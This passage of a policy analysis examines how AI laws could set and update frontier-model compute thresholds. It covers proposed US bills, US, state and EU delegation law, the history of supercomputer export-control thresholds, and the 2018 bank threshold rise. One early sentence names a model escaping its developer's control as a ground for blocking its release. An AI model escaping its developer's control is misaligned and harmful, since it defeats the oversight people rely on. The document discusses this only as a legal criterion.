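The blocking power in Anthropic's draft bill drew the angriest response. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses a similar level of harm, but lets the Commerce Secretary act first and a court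 review the final order afterwards.

Requiring the government to go to court first helps protect a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons. But it takes time, and the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, perhaps with evidence that only the developer holds. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

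The draft would also override some state laws. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had asked Congress to override state law only in the "specific frontier governance functions" that a federal law expressly took over, and to resolve doubts in favour of the states. After the criticism, the company admitted that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

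### A definition that CAISI would maintain

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed defining frontier models by their capabilities instead, with CAISI responsible for keeping the definition up to date. Such a definition could cover the 3 × 10^25 model that helps a novice make a pathogen and exempt a larger model that can't. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could do neither, because the bill allows changes to its numbers but not to what they measure.

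CAISI is a sensible choice because it already tests models, though the law would probably still need a compute or spending threshold as a first filter.

The Commerce Department created CAISI without a statute, so a later administration could reorganise or close it, much as President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The June draft would give CAISI a basis in law, but that section would also expire after three years. A lasting power to update the definition would need a more permanent institution.

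### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the three texts was law in early December. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors had moved on to the FRONTIER Act. That bill was before the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred on 23 July to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Anthropic's draft was a company proposal awaiting revision.

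A proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, may matter more. Semafor reported in September that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not yet released its text. Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which suggests a narrower law than the FRONTIER Act.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

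## Legal limits on letting agencies change a statute's threshold

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and an official raised its compute threshold, anyone harmed by the change could challenge it in court. They could argue that Congress had no right to give the official that power, or that the official had gone beyond what the statute allows. The Supreme Court has almost always rejected the first argument, but it has become more receptive to the second.

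### Laws that wait for a fact

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer that power. But since the 1790s Congress has written laws that depend on an official's findings. An 1810 law provided that if either Britain or France stopped violating America's neutral trade, and the other didn't follow within three months, old trade restrictions would again apply to the country that hadn't stopped. In November 1810, President Madison declared that France had stopped. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1813.

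The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Field v. Clark* (1892). An 1890 law let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter duty-free. The President had to suspend that exemption for any producing country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had set the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee. The Court held that Congress had made the law when it provided for the suspension "upon a named contingency", and that the President only determined whether the contingency had occurred.

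This reasoning covers most triggers, including O'Keefe and Frazier's clause that would bring an export rule into effect once the Secretary of Commerce certified a cheap automated test. But deciding that a foreign duty is unreasonable takes judgement as well as fact-finding. Two justices, Lamar and Fuller, thought the section handed over legislative power.

*J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) concerned a President's change to a number set by statute. A 1922 law told the President to adjust import duties to offset differences in production costs between the United States and the main competing country. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Supreme Court upheld the increase because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. It added that Congress may let an official decide when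 a law takes effect if the right date depends on future conditions.

The 1922 law also contained safeguards that would suit an AI statute. A commission had to investigate and hold a public hearing before any change, and the new duty took effect 30 days after the President announced it. No duty could move more than 50% from the rate in the statute, so Coolidge's increase was the largest the law allowed. A 50% limit would be far too tight for a training compute threshold, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows by about that much every three months.

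### The doctrine after 2025

The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the intelligible principle doctrine "remarkably lax". The comment discusses *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the latest attempt to tighten the doctrine.

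Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidise service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. The law described the service as an "evolving level" that the FCC would redefine periodically as technology advanced. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charges. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC had to collect what the programmes needed and no more.

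The Court also accepted the evolving definition of universal service. Justice Kagan wrote that if Congress had defined it as a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change which services it subsidised, but each had to be essential, widely used and affordable. The ruling strongly supports self-updating definitions, as long as the statute fixes the purpose and criteria that guide the updates.

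The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. It requires the Under Secretary to cover what presents catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, which limits the choice in both directions, much as "sufficient" does. If Congress copied President Biden's instruction to update a definition "as needed" into a statute, a court would find less guidance in it. The Court also expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical term. A threshold that covered a dozen AI laboratories would therefore need less guidance from Congress than one that covered much of the software industry.

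The three dissenters objected mainly to letting an agency set what they considered a tax. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch had proposed a stricter rule for delegation in general, under which Congress would make "all the relevant policy decisions" and agencies would fill in details. He still accepted laws that depend on an official's finding of fact. If the Court adopted his approach, triggers would probably survive, but a broad power to choose a new threshold might not.

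In the same case, the Court allowed a private company to calculate the figures behind the FCC's charges because the FCC had the final say. In 1936, the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. Congress could therefore have a research institute such as Epoch AI estimate the size of the largest training run each year, but an official should have to approve the estimate.

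A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run raises a less familiar problem, because the company with the largest run moves the threshold for its rivals. That company is probably more like France in 1810, whose conduct triggered a consequence Congress had already set, than like the coal producers, though a rival might argue the opposite.

### A number that nobody may change

A statute that contains a number but no updating clause leaves an agency in a much weaker position. The leading example is *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The Clean Air Act required permits for factories, power plants and other sources that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the permit and the type of source. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began regulating greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules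 now covered those gases too. But sources emit greenhouse gases in far larger quantities than ordinary pollutants, so the old limits would have covered shops, offices and apartment buildings. The EPA estimated the results:

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory limits |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
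| Sources needing operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

In 2010, the EPA raised the Clean Air Act's permitting threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, to spare millions of small businesses a burden that it thought Congress had never intended. The Supreme Court struck down the change in 2014, holding that an agency can't revise clear statutory terms because they work badly in practice. Justice Scalia wrote that it was hard to imagine a less ambiguous term than a precise numerical threshold.

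The EPA could still regulate most of the emissions it had wanted to cover. The Court let it regulate greenhouse gases from sources that needed permits anyway because of other pollutants. Those sources produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources, while the additional sources the EPA had wanted to cover produced 3%.

The same rule would probably stop a federal agency from correcting an outdated compute threshold without permission from Congress. Suppose a federal law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by 2030 there were 200 such models but the agency had staff to supervise only 20. The agency could inspect the most worrying models first, but it couldn't raise the threshold to 10^27 by regulation.

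An agency can sometimes get nearly the same result as raising a threshold by not enforcing the law. This wouldn't have solved the EPA's problem, because the Clean Air Act let private citizens sue polluters. In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53's main provisions, so an Attorney General could quietly choose not to seek them over obsolete models. Developers who ignored the law would still be breaking it, and the next Attorney General could decide to seek penalties. Non-enforcement also can't lower a threshold, because an official can't enforce duties for a model the statute doesn't cover.

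The EPA case also shows how a new way of counting can make an old number unworkable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the compute a widely used model uses to answer users can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. If a loosely written law referred to compute "used by" a model, an agency might count this compute too, and many small but popular models would cross 10^26. The agency couldn't then fix the problem by raising the threshold to 10^29. The Court's reasoning suggests that the agency should instead reconsider what it counts.

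### Redefining "frontier model"

If a statute leaves a term vague, an agency has more room to define it, though less than it used to. Under *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means and give weight to an agency's view only to the extent that they find it persuasive.

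*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. A federal law required efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower wasn't small. A court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court would choose the better reading itself unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

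An agency that set a numerical threshold for "frontier model" without express permission would face the same risk. Suppose Congress enacted the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which also covered models expected to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency might calculate that 10^25 operations were enough to reach that performance by 2026 and publish that figure as a binding threshold. If the statute didn't authorise this, a company could ask a court to reject the figure.

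Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term, so the usual remedy is to write the power into the statute. But the wording can be too narrow, as it is in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress authorises an agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency probably can't switch to a test of hacking ability when small models become dangerous.

Broad wording carries a different risk. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives a hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for covered models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new and valuable kind of AI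 that needs little training compute. A court might decide that such general wording didn't clearly authorise such a large expansion.

The justices disagree about how heavily courts should rely on the major questions doctrine. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law didn't let President Trump impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by interpreting the statute in the ordinary way, and the three dissenters thought the law clearly allowed tariffs.

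Both groups in the majority declined to find a large new power in the word "regulate". A president who tried to regulate AI under an old statute would probably meet similar resistance. Critics of President Biden's reporting duty, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, could have made this argument if the duty had lasted.

Describing a threshold as a matter of national security may not exempt it from the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases. But three justices applied it in the tariff case, which concerned declared emergencies and foreign trade.

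### State constitutions and federal definitions

These federal doctrines don't govern how a state legislature shares power with its own agencies. California's main test comes from *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), a case about a proposed ordinance that would have guaranteed firefighters in the city of Alhambra at least the average wage paid to firefighters by the city and county of Los Angeles. Opponents argued that this let Los Angeles set Alhambra's wages.

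The California Supreme Court allowed the proposal. It held that a legislature must settle the fundamental issues itself and provide a way to ensure that others carry out its policy properly. Alhambra's voters would settle the fundamental issue by deciding to match nearby pay. They also had a practical safeguard, because Los Angeles had as much reason as Alhambra to avoid overpaying firefighters.

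The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have met this test, because it set the policy and limited the Attorney General's discretion. So the legislature probably replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice for political reasons, not because the state constitution required it.

Tying a state definition to future federal law is riskier. If California defined a frontier model as whatever federal law covered "from time to time", a federal official could change the scope of California law without any action by California. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court warned that adopting future federal laws or regulations in advance is generally an unconstitutional delegation. The court avoided the problem by reading a state law as referring to a treaty as it stood when the state law passed. For income tax, New York's constitution expressly lets the legislature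 define income by reference to federal law as it changes.

*Kugler* offers a possible defence of an automatic link, but the safeguard would be weaker than it was for Alhambra, because Los Angeles had to pay the wages it set. A federal official who raised a threshold to save federal staff time would not be affected if California stopped receiving safety reports. California's yearly recommendations avoid the problem because only the legislature can adopt them.

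### Is the EU's threshold "essential"?

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU law may authorise the Commission to supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power.

Parliament and the Council can't settle whether a matter is essential simply by delegating it. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under a delegated power. The rules let border guards stop, search and seize ships. The court considered granting such powers a political choice for the legislature, partly because they interfere with people's fundamental rights. It held that what counts as essential must be decided on objective factors that judges can review.

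The AI Act's compute threshold is probably not an essential element of the Act, because the legislature itself chose the underlying test, high-impact capabilities, and the threshold only creates a presumption that developers can contest. The Act also states the purpose of any change to the threshold, as Article 290 requires. A company could still argue that the threshold is essential because it largely determines who bears the Act's heaviest duties for models.

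This argument weakens as the change gets larger. Moving the threshold to 10^26 would update the presumption. Moving it to 10^30 would leave the presumption covering no existing model, and lowering it to 10^22 would extend the presumption to hundreds of models well below the frontier, so either of these changes would look more like a new policy than an update.

The Commission also has to choose measures that fit the law's purpose. An EU law required energy labels to reflect the energy that appliances consume in use, but the Commission's rules required vacuum cleaners to be tested empty. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the rules, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law. If the Commission added a benchmark to the AI Act that was a poor measure of how a model compares with the most advanced ones, a developer could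 make a similar argument.

Congress couldn't copy the EU's main political safeguard, which lets either Parliament or the Council block a delegated act. The US Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress can't cancel an official's decision on its own. Congress can overturn a regulation only if both houses pass a measure and send it to the president, who will often support the agency.

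### How long a new rule takes

The earlier example assumed that an American agency could change a threshold in 18 months, which may be optimistic. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that the workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

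Changing one number should be simpler than most of these rules, but if the largest training run grew fivefold each year, it would grow 625-fold in four years. Under President Biden's order, the Commerce Department took almost 11 months just to propose a rule that left the threshold unchanged.

White House review often delays agency rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews economically significant rules, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this typically takes several months. The office can waive its review, or Congress can exempt a rule from it. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

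Without such help from Congress, an agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes public comments. It usually has to show good cause, meaning that the normal steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for an interim rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

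These shortcuts are common. In another 2012 report, the GAO estimated that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of the rules that the GAO sampled from this group, but in 26 of those cases they never responded to the comments or issued a follow-up rule. A threshold set this way could therefore stay in force for years without the agency responding to criticism of it.

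Courts interpret good cause narrowly and can strike down a rule if the agency's reason for skipping public comment is weak. An agency that has seen training runs grow fivefold every year will struggle to argue that an outdated threshold is an emergency. It would have a better case if testers discovered that a model just below the threshold could help a novice make a pathogen. For routine updates, a formula is safer because the agency only calculates and publishes the result, so public comment is arguably "unnecessary".

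### Drafting a clause that can survive

Suppose Congress wanted an updating clause that gave an agency real discretion but could withstand a lawsuit. It might write:

1. The Secretary of Commerce shall set the threshold at the level that best separates models presenting a catastrophic risk, as defined in this Act, from those that do not.
2. The Secretary may raise or lower the threshold, and may replace training compute with development cost or tested capability.
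3. No single change to a compute threshold may exceed a factor of ten.
4. The Secretary shall publish a proposal every January, and a final decision with reasons within 180 days.
5. If a court sets aside a change, the previous threshold applies.

The first sentence provides the intelligible principle, which works better if the Act defines catastrophic risk precisely. Giving the power to the Secretary is also less risky than giving it to an independent AI commission, because Justice Kavanaugh has suggested applying a stricter nondelegation test to independent agencies, whose leaders the president can't dismiss at will.

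The second sentence avoids the problem in the licensing example, because a court could hardly call a capability test an unexpected power if the statute mentions it. It is also the sentence most open to attack if the Court tightens the nondelegation doctrine, since choosing what to measure is closer to making policy than adjusting a number. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying which capabilities count.

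Limiting each increase to a factor of ten leaves room for a year's growth at the current rate while preventing the Secretary from effectively abolishing the law with one very large increase. The Court doesn't require a numerical limit, but the dissenters in the FCC case wanted one on charges, and including one here might reassure judges who share their concerns. The 180-day deadline is ambitious given the GAO's figures, so Congress would probably also have to exempt the rule from White House review.

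The last sentence prevents a successful lawsuit from leaving the law without a threshold. The importers in *Field v. Clark* argued that the whole tariff act should be struck down if the President's power was invalid. The Court replied that the tariffs they had paid would be valid even without that power. An AI law's obligations, however, can't be enforced without a definition of who must meet them. SB 1047 had a partial version of this safeguard, since its original compute threshold would have stayed in force until the state agency adopted a new one.

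## Computer export controls and their repeatedly raised threshold

The United States has regulated computing power before, with a threshold that officials could change. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to export computers above a certain speed to many countries, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design nuclear weapons. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like training compute, which is a total rather than a speed, MTOPS is an easily calculated proxy for a danger that is hard to measure directly.

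### From 195 to 190,000

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the changes for Congress. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for exports above 195 MTOPS. Few supercomputers existed then, and American companies made almost all of them. In 1996 the department began sorting countries into four tiers by risk. Close allies in the first tier needed no licence, while countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument concerned the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. The table's figures from 1996 onward are the thresholds for civilian buyers in that tier.

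| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Military buyers in the third tier had a lower threshold than civilian buyers, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the August 2000 change gave both groups the same threshold.

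Over the ten years the threshold rose almost a thousandfold, equivalent to doubling every year. It did not rise for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose five times in two and a half years. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules the faster ones would have needed a licence for export to China.

### The President's power to move the line

McLoughlin and Fergusson describe reports that Russia had evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and that a Chinese military research institute had acquired another from Sun Microsystems. In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998.

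The Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required a company to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. If any of these agencies objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a licence.

The President could change the 2,000 figure after sending Congress a report that covered, at a minimum:

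1. how far other countries could already supply computers between the old and new levels;
2. all the potential military uses of computers at the new level;
3. the effect of those uses on national security.

The new figure took effect only after a waiting period, which was initially 180 days. Computer exporters wanted a shorter wait, but officials responsible for security had serious concerns about shortening it, according to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000. That October, Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The Act didn't require Congress to approve an increase, so blocking one would have required a new law.

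### What the wait delayed

The waiting period applied to the level at which exporters had to notify Commerce. Commerce set the licence threshold in its own regulations and could raise it at once.

The licence threshold and the notification level soon diverged. *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a Commerce Department page from early 2001, gives the dates. President Clinton reported the 28,000 MTOPS level to Congress on 30 August 2000, and Commerce raised the licence threshold to that level on 13 October. The notification level did not rise to 28,000 until 26 February 2001, by which time Commerce had already raised the licence threshold again, to 85,000. The new notification level lasted 22 days, because the 60-day wait for the next increase ended on 20 March.

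In the meantime, exporters had to give notice of sales that no longer needed a licence. This gave the other agencies a last chance to object, but it didn't stop the licence threshold from rising while Congress was still considering the President's reasons.

Computers were also improving quickly compared with the margin officials allowed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains how they chose a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn. Officials expected eight-processor, 26,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the threshold about 8% higher. If computers were improving as fast as the threshold had risen since 1992, they would have used up that margin in less than six weeks. At that rate, they would have improved by about 12% in 60 days and 41% in 180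 days. The largest AI training runs currently grow by about 30% in 60 days.

### Auditors, officials and the computer industry

The law also required GAO to review the President's justifications, and GAO repeatedly found them inadequate. The President's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between the old threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000. GAO also found that the report did not assess how any particular use would affect national security. Defense officials said they had relied on a 1998 study because they lacked the resources for a new one.

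The evidence for the 2002 increase was weaker still. The Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, which together ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies as suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002, and that some of the others had no plans to make one.

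The administration had relied on information from the industry. An August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs, had prompted the change. Commerce could have formally studied what foreign companies were selling, but its officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

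There was also little sign that the old threshold was costing American companies many sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year.

A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The new threshold was 19 times that level. Defense officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and what the administration thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

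Commerce Secretary Donald Evans replied that the review had been thorough and that the Act's fixed criteria ignored how the technology was changing. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said nobody could control these computers effectively any more. It argued that weapons designers could do most of their work on unrestricted machines, even if the work took slightly longer. If so, a threshold chosen for its military significance would have been unenforceable.

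Computer companies argued that export controls shifted sales to foreign rivals and reduced the income that paid for American research. McLoughlin and Fergusson found some merit in this argument but noted that only about 3% of American exports of computers and components went to China in 2004.

GAO's criticism didn't reverse any of the increases. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, still had a threshold of 28,000, and some complained that the United States had acted alone. The group adopted the American figure in December 2002 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

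### When buyers could link small computers together

The State Department based its argument on clustering, which means connecting many ordinary computers to work on a problem together. GAO itself had called the export controls "ineffective" for this reason in 2000. Builders had used readily available parts to make clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time. Evans quoted this finding back to GAO two years later. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that a higher threshold would let China and Russia avoid those difficulties. That is a fair answer, but it means the controls could mostly just slow down a determined buyer.

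Even for a single machine, MTOPS had become a poor measure. It depended heavily on the chip's speed and ignored how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls.

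The 1998 Act made this problem harder to fix because it named MTOPS as the measure. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, since no meaningful standard existed, but kept them because the Act required them. That December the United States refused to support a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the Wassenaar rules, partly because of the Act. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the Act's provisions on computers.

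### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in scientific work. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of such operations per second by a weight, then adds up the results:

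performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The new measure multiplies a processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to perform the same calculation on long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The bureau set the threshold at 0.75 "weighted teraflops", the measure's unit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of an AMD Opteron processor of the time, which performed 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 trillion, for a weighted figure of 0.00156. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scored about 1.6, more than twice the threshold. But if a buyer put the same 1,024 processors in 256 small servers and connected them by Ethernet, an ordinary office network, the cluster scored only 0.006, because the rules counted just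 one server, however many the buyer linked.

The new measure therefore didn't solve the clustering problem. The government decided it couldn't control ordinary clusters and concentrated on specialised machines, which it thought it could control. This was more realistic than the old approach, although it left much computing power outside the controls.

In 2002 Evans told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require amending the statute. But in 2006 the President reported the new measure and threshold to Congress under the existing power to adjust the MTOPS level, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule 80 days later. An AI agency that tried to replace a compute threshold with a capability test under a similar power would run a considerable risk in court today.

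*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (GAO, 2006) again found that the President's report didn't fully meet the Act's requirements. The new threshold also needed updating, and the government raised it in 2016, for example, after another report to Congress (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2016). By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) expected single processors to reach up to 2 weighted teraflops, well above the 2006 threshold for an entire computer.

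### Applying the lessons to AI

American officials used their updating power often, while the European Commission has yet to use its power over the AI Act's threshold. One likely reason is that computer makers lost sales or had to file paperwork whenever an ordinary machine exceeded the threshold, so they kept asking for increases and supplied the evidence for them. No group with similar resources had a commercial reason to ask for a lower threshold. AI developers would have the same incentive to seek increases under a compute threshold, and an agency without its own technical staff would depend on them for information.

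Changing the measure was much harder than raising the threshold. Officials raised the threshold five times in the 30 months from July 1999, but took eleven years after the 1995 study to drop MTOPS. AI laws that name only training compute could have the same problem, because a developer can get around a compute threshold by running many small models together, much as buyers got around MTOPS by clustering computers. Current chip controls use more than one measure. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted case-by-case licensing for sales to China of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth.

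A threshold for training AI models domestically is harder to enforce than one for exporting computers. An official could usually work out a computer's rating from the manufacturer's published specifications, but often only the developer knows how much compute was used to train a model.

The argument about foreign suppliers is weaker for a domestic safety law. Refusing to sell a computer achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent one elsewhere, but testing an American model for dangerous abilities is still useful when a foreign company has a similar model. However, foreign competition might make the law more costly for American developers.

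Raising a threshold too far may also be easier to correct for AI than it was for computer exports. Lowering the export threshold wouldn't bring back a computer that had already reached China, and in 2002 American officials had yet to complete more than 700 checks on computers exported there. A developer that trains models in the United States remains subject to American law, so a legislature or agency could restore the developer's duties by lowering the threshold again, although it couldn't recall weights that the developer had already published. The FRONTIER Act would give up much of this advantage, because its Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds.

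## The 2018 rise in the US bank threshold and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The computer export thresholds rose many times without any public disaster that critics could trace to a particular increase, but a large bank failure followed the increase in the US bank threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, which had just over $210 billion in assets, lost more than $40 billion of deposits in one day, and regulators closed it the next.

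### The $50 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply "enhanced prudential standards" to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. A bank holding company owns one or more banks. The standards included higher capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), more assets that the bank could quickly turn into cash, yearly stress tests and a plan for winding the company up if it failed.

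The trigger was automatic, so nobody had to decide that a particular bank was dangerous. But Dodd-Frank left it to a council of regulators to designate other financial companies, such as insurers, one at a time. Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, drew this contrast when he opened its hearing *Measuring the Systemic Importance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2015).

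Section 165 also had a small updating clause. If the council recommended it, the Fed could set a threshold above $50 billion for some standards, including the wind-up plans, but not for capital, liquidity or stress tests. Like the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, the Fed could not go below the number in the statute. The regulators never used the power, and banks that wanted a higher threshold went to Congress.

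Critics of the $50 billion line had a reasonable case. SIFMA's *Senate Banking on Systemic Importance of U.S. BHCs* (2015), a trade association's summary of the hearing, records that Shelby called the line "arbitrary". He thought it caught banks whose failure would not spread to others, burdened lenders to small businesses and stretched regulators too thin. Some Democrats partly agreed. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, told another hearing that a $50 billion bank "is not the same as J.P. Morgan", which was about 50 times larger, according to SIFMA's *Senate Banking on Regional Bank Regulation*. But Brown added that the standards were also there to prevent the next crisis, and he wanted any changes to be modest. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also thought the line was too low. He joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015.

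Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, asked senators in 2015 to raise the threshold. He argued that leaving it unchanged would raise costs for customers, Fortune (2023) reports. The bank was then approaching the $50 billion threshold, so its own costs were also at stake. A lobbying effort of about half a million dollars followed, according to Mother Jones (2023). That is little by Washington standards, and many other banks wanted the same change, so Silicon Valley Bank probably didn't decide the outcome.

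### What Congress changed

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act became law in May 2018, in a year when no insured American bank failed. It had support from both parties and passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*.

The act changed section 165 in several steps:

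1. The line for automatic coverage rose from $50 billion to $250 billion. The largest internationally connected banks stayed covered whatever their size.
2. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion left the regime at once, except for a duty to have a risk committee.
3. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion would leave 18 months later, unless the Fed chose to keep them in.
4. The Fed could apply any of the standards to one of these middle-sized banks, or to all of them, if it found this appropriate for financial stability or for the bank's own safety and soundness.
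5. The Fed had previously been allowed to vary the standards according to a bank's risk. Now it had to.

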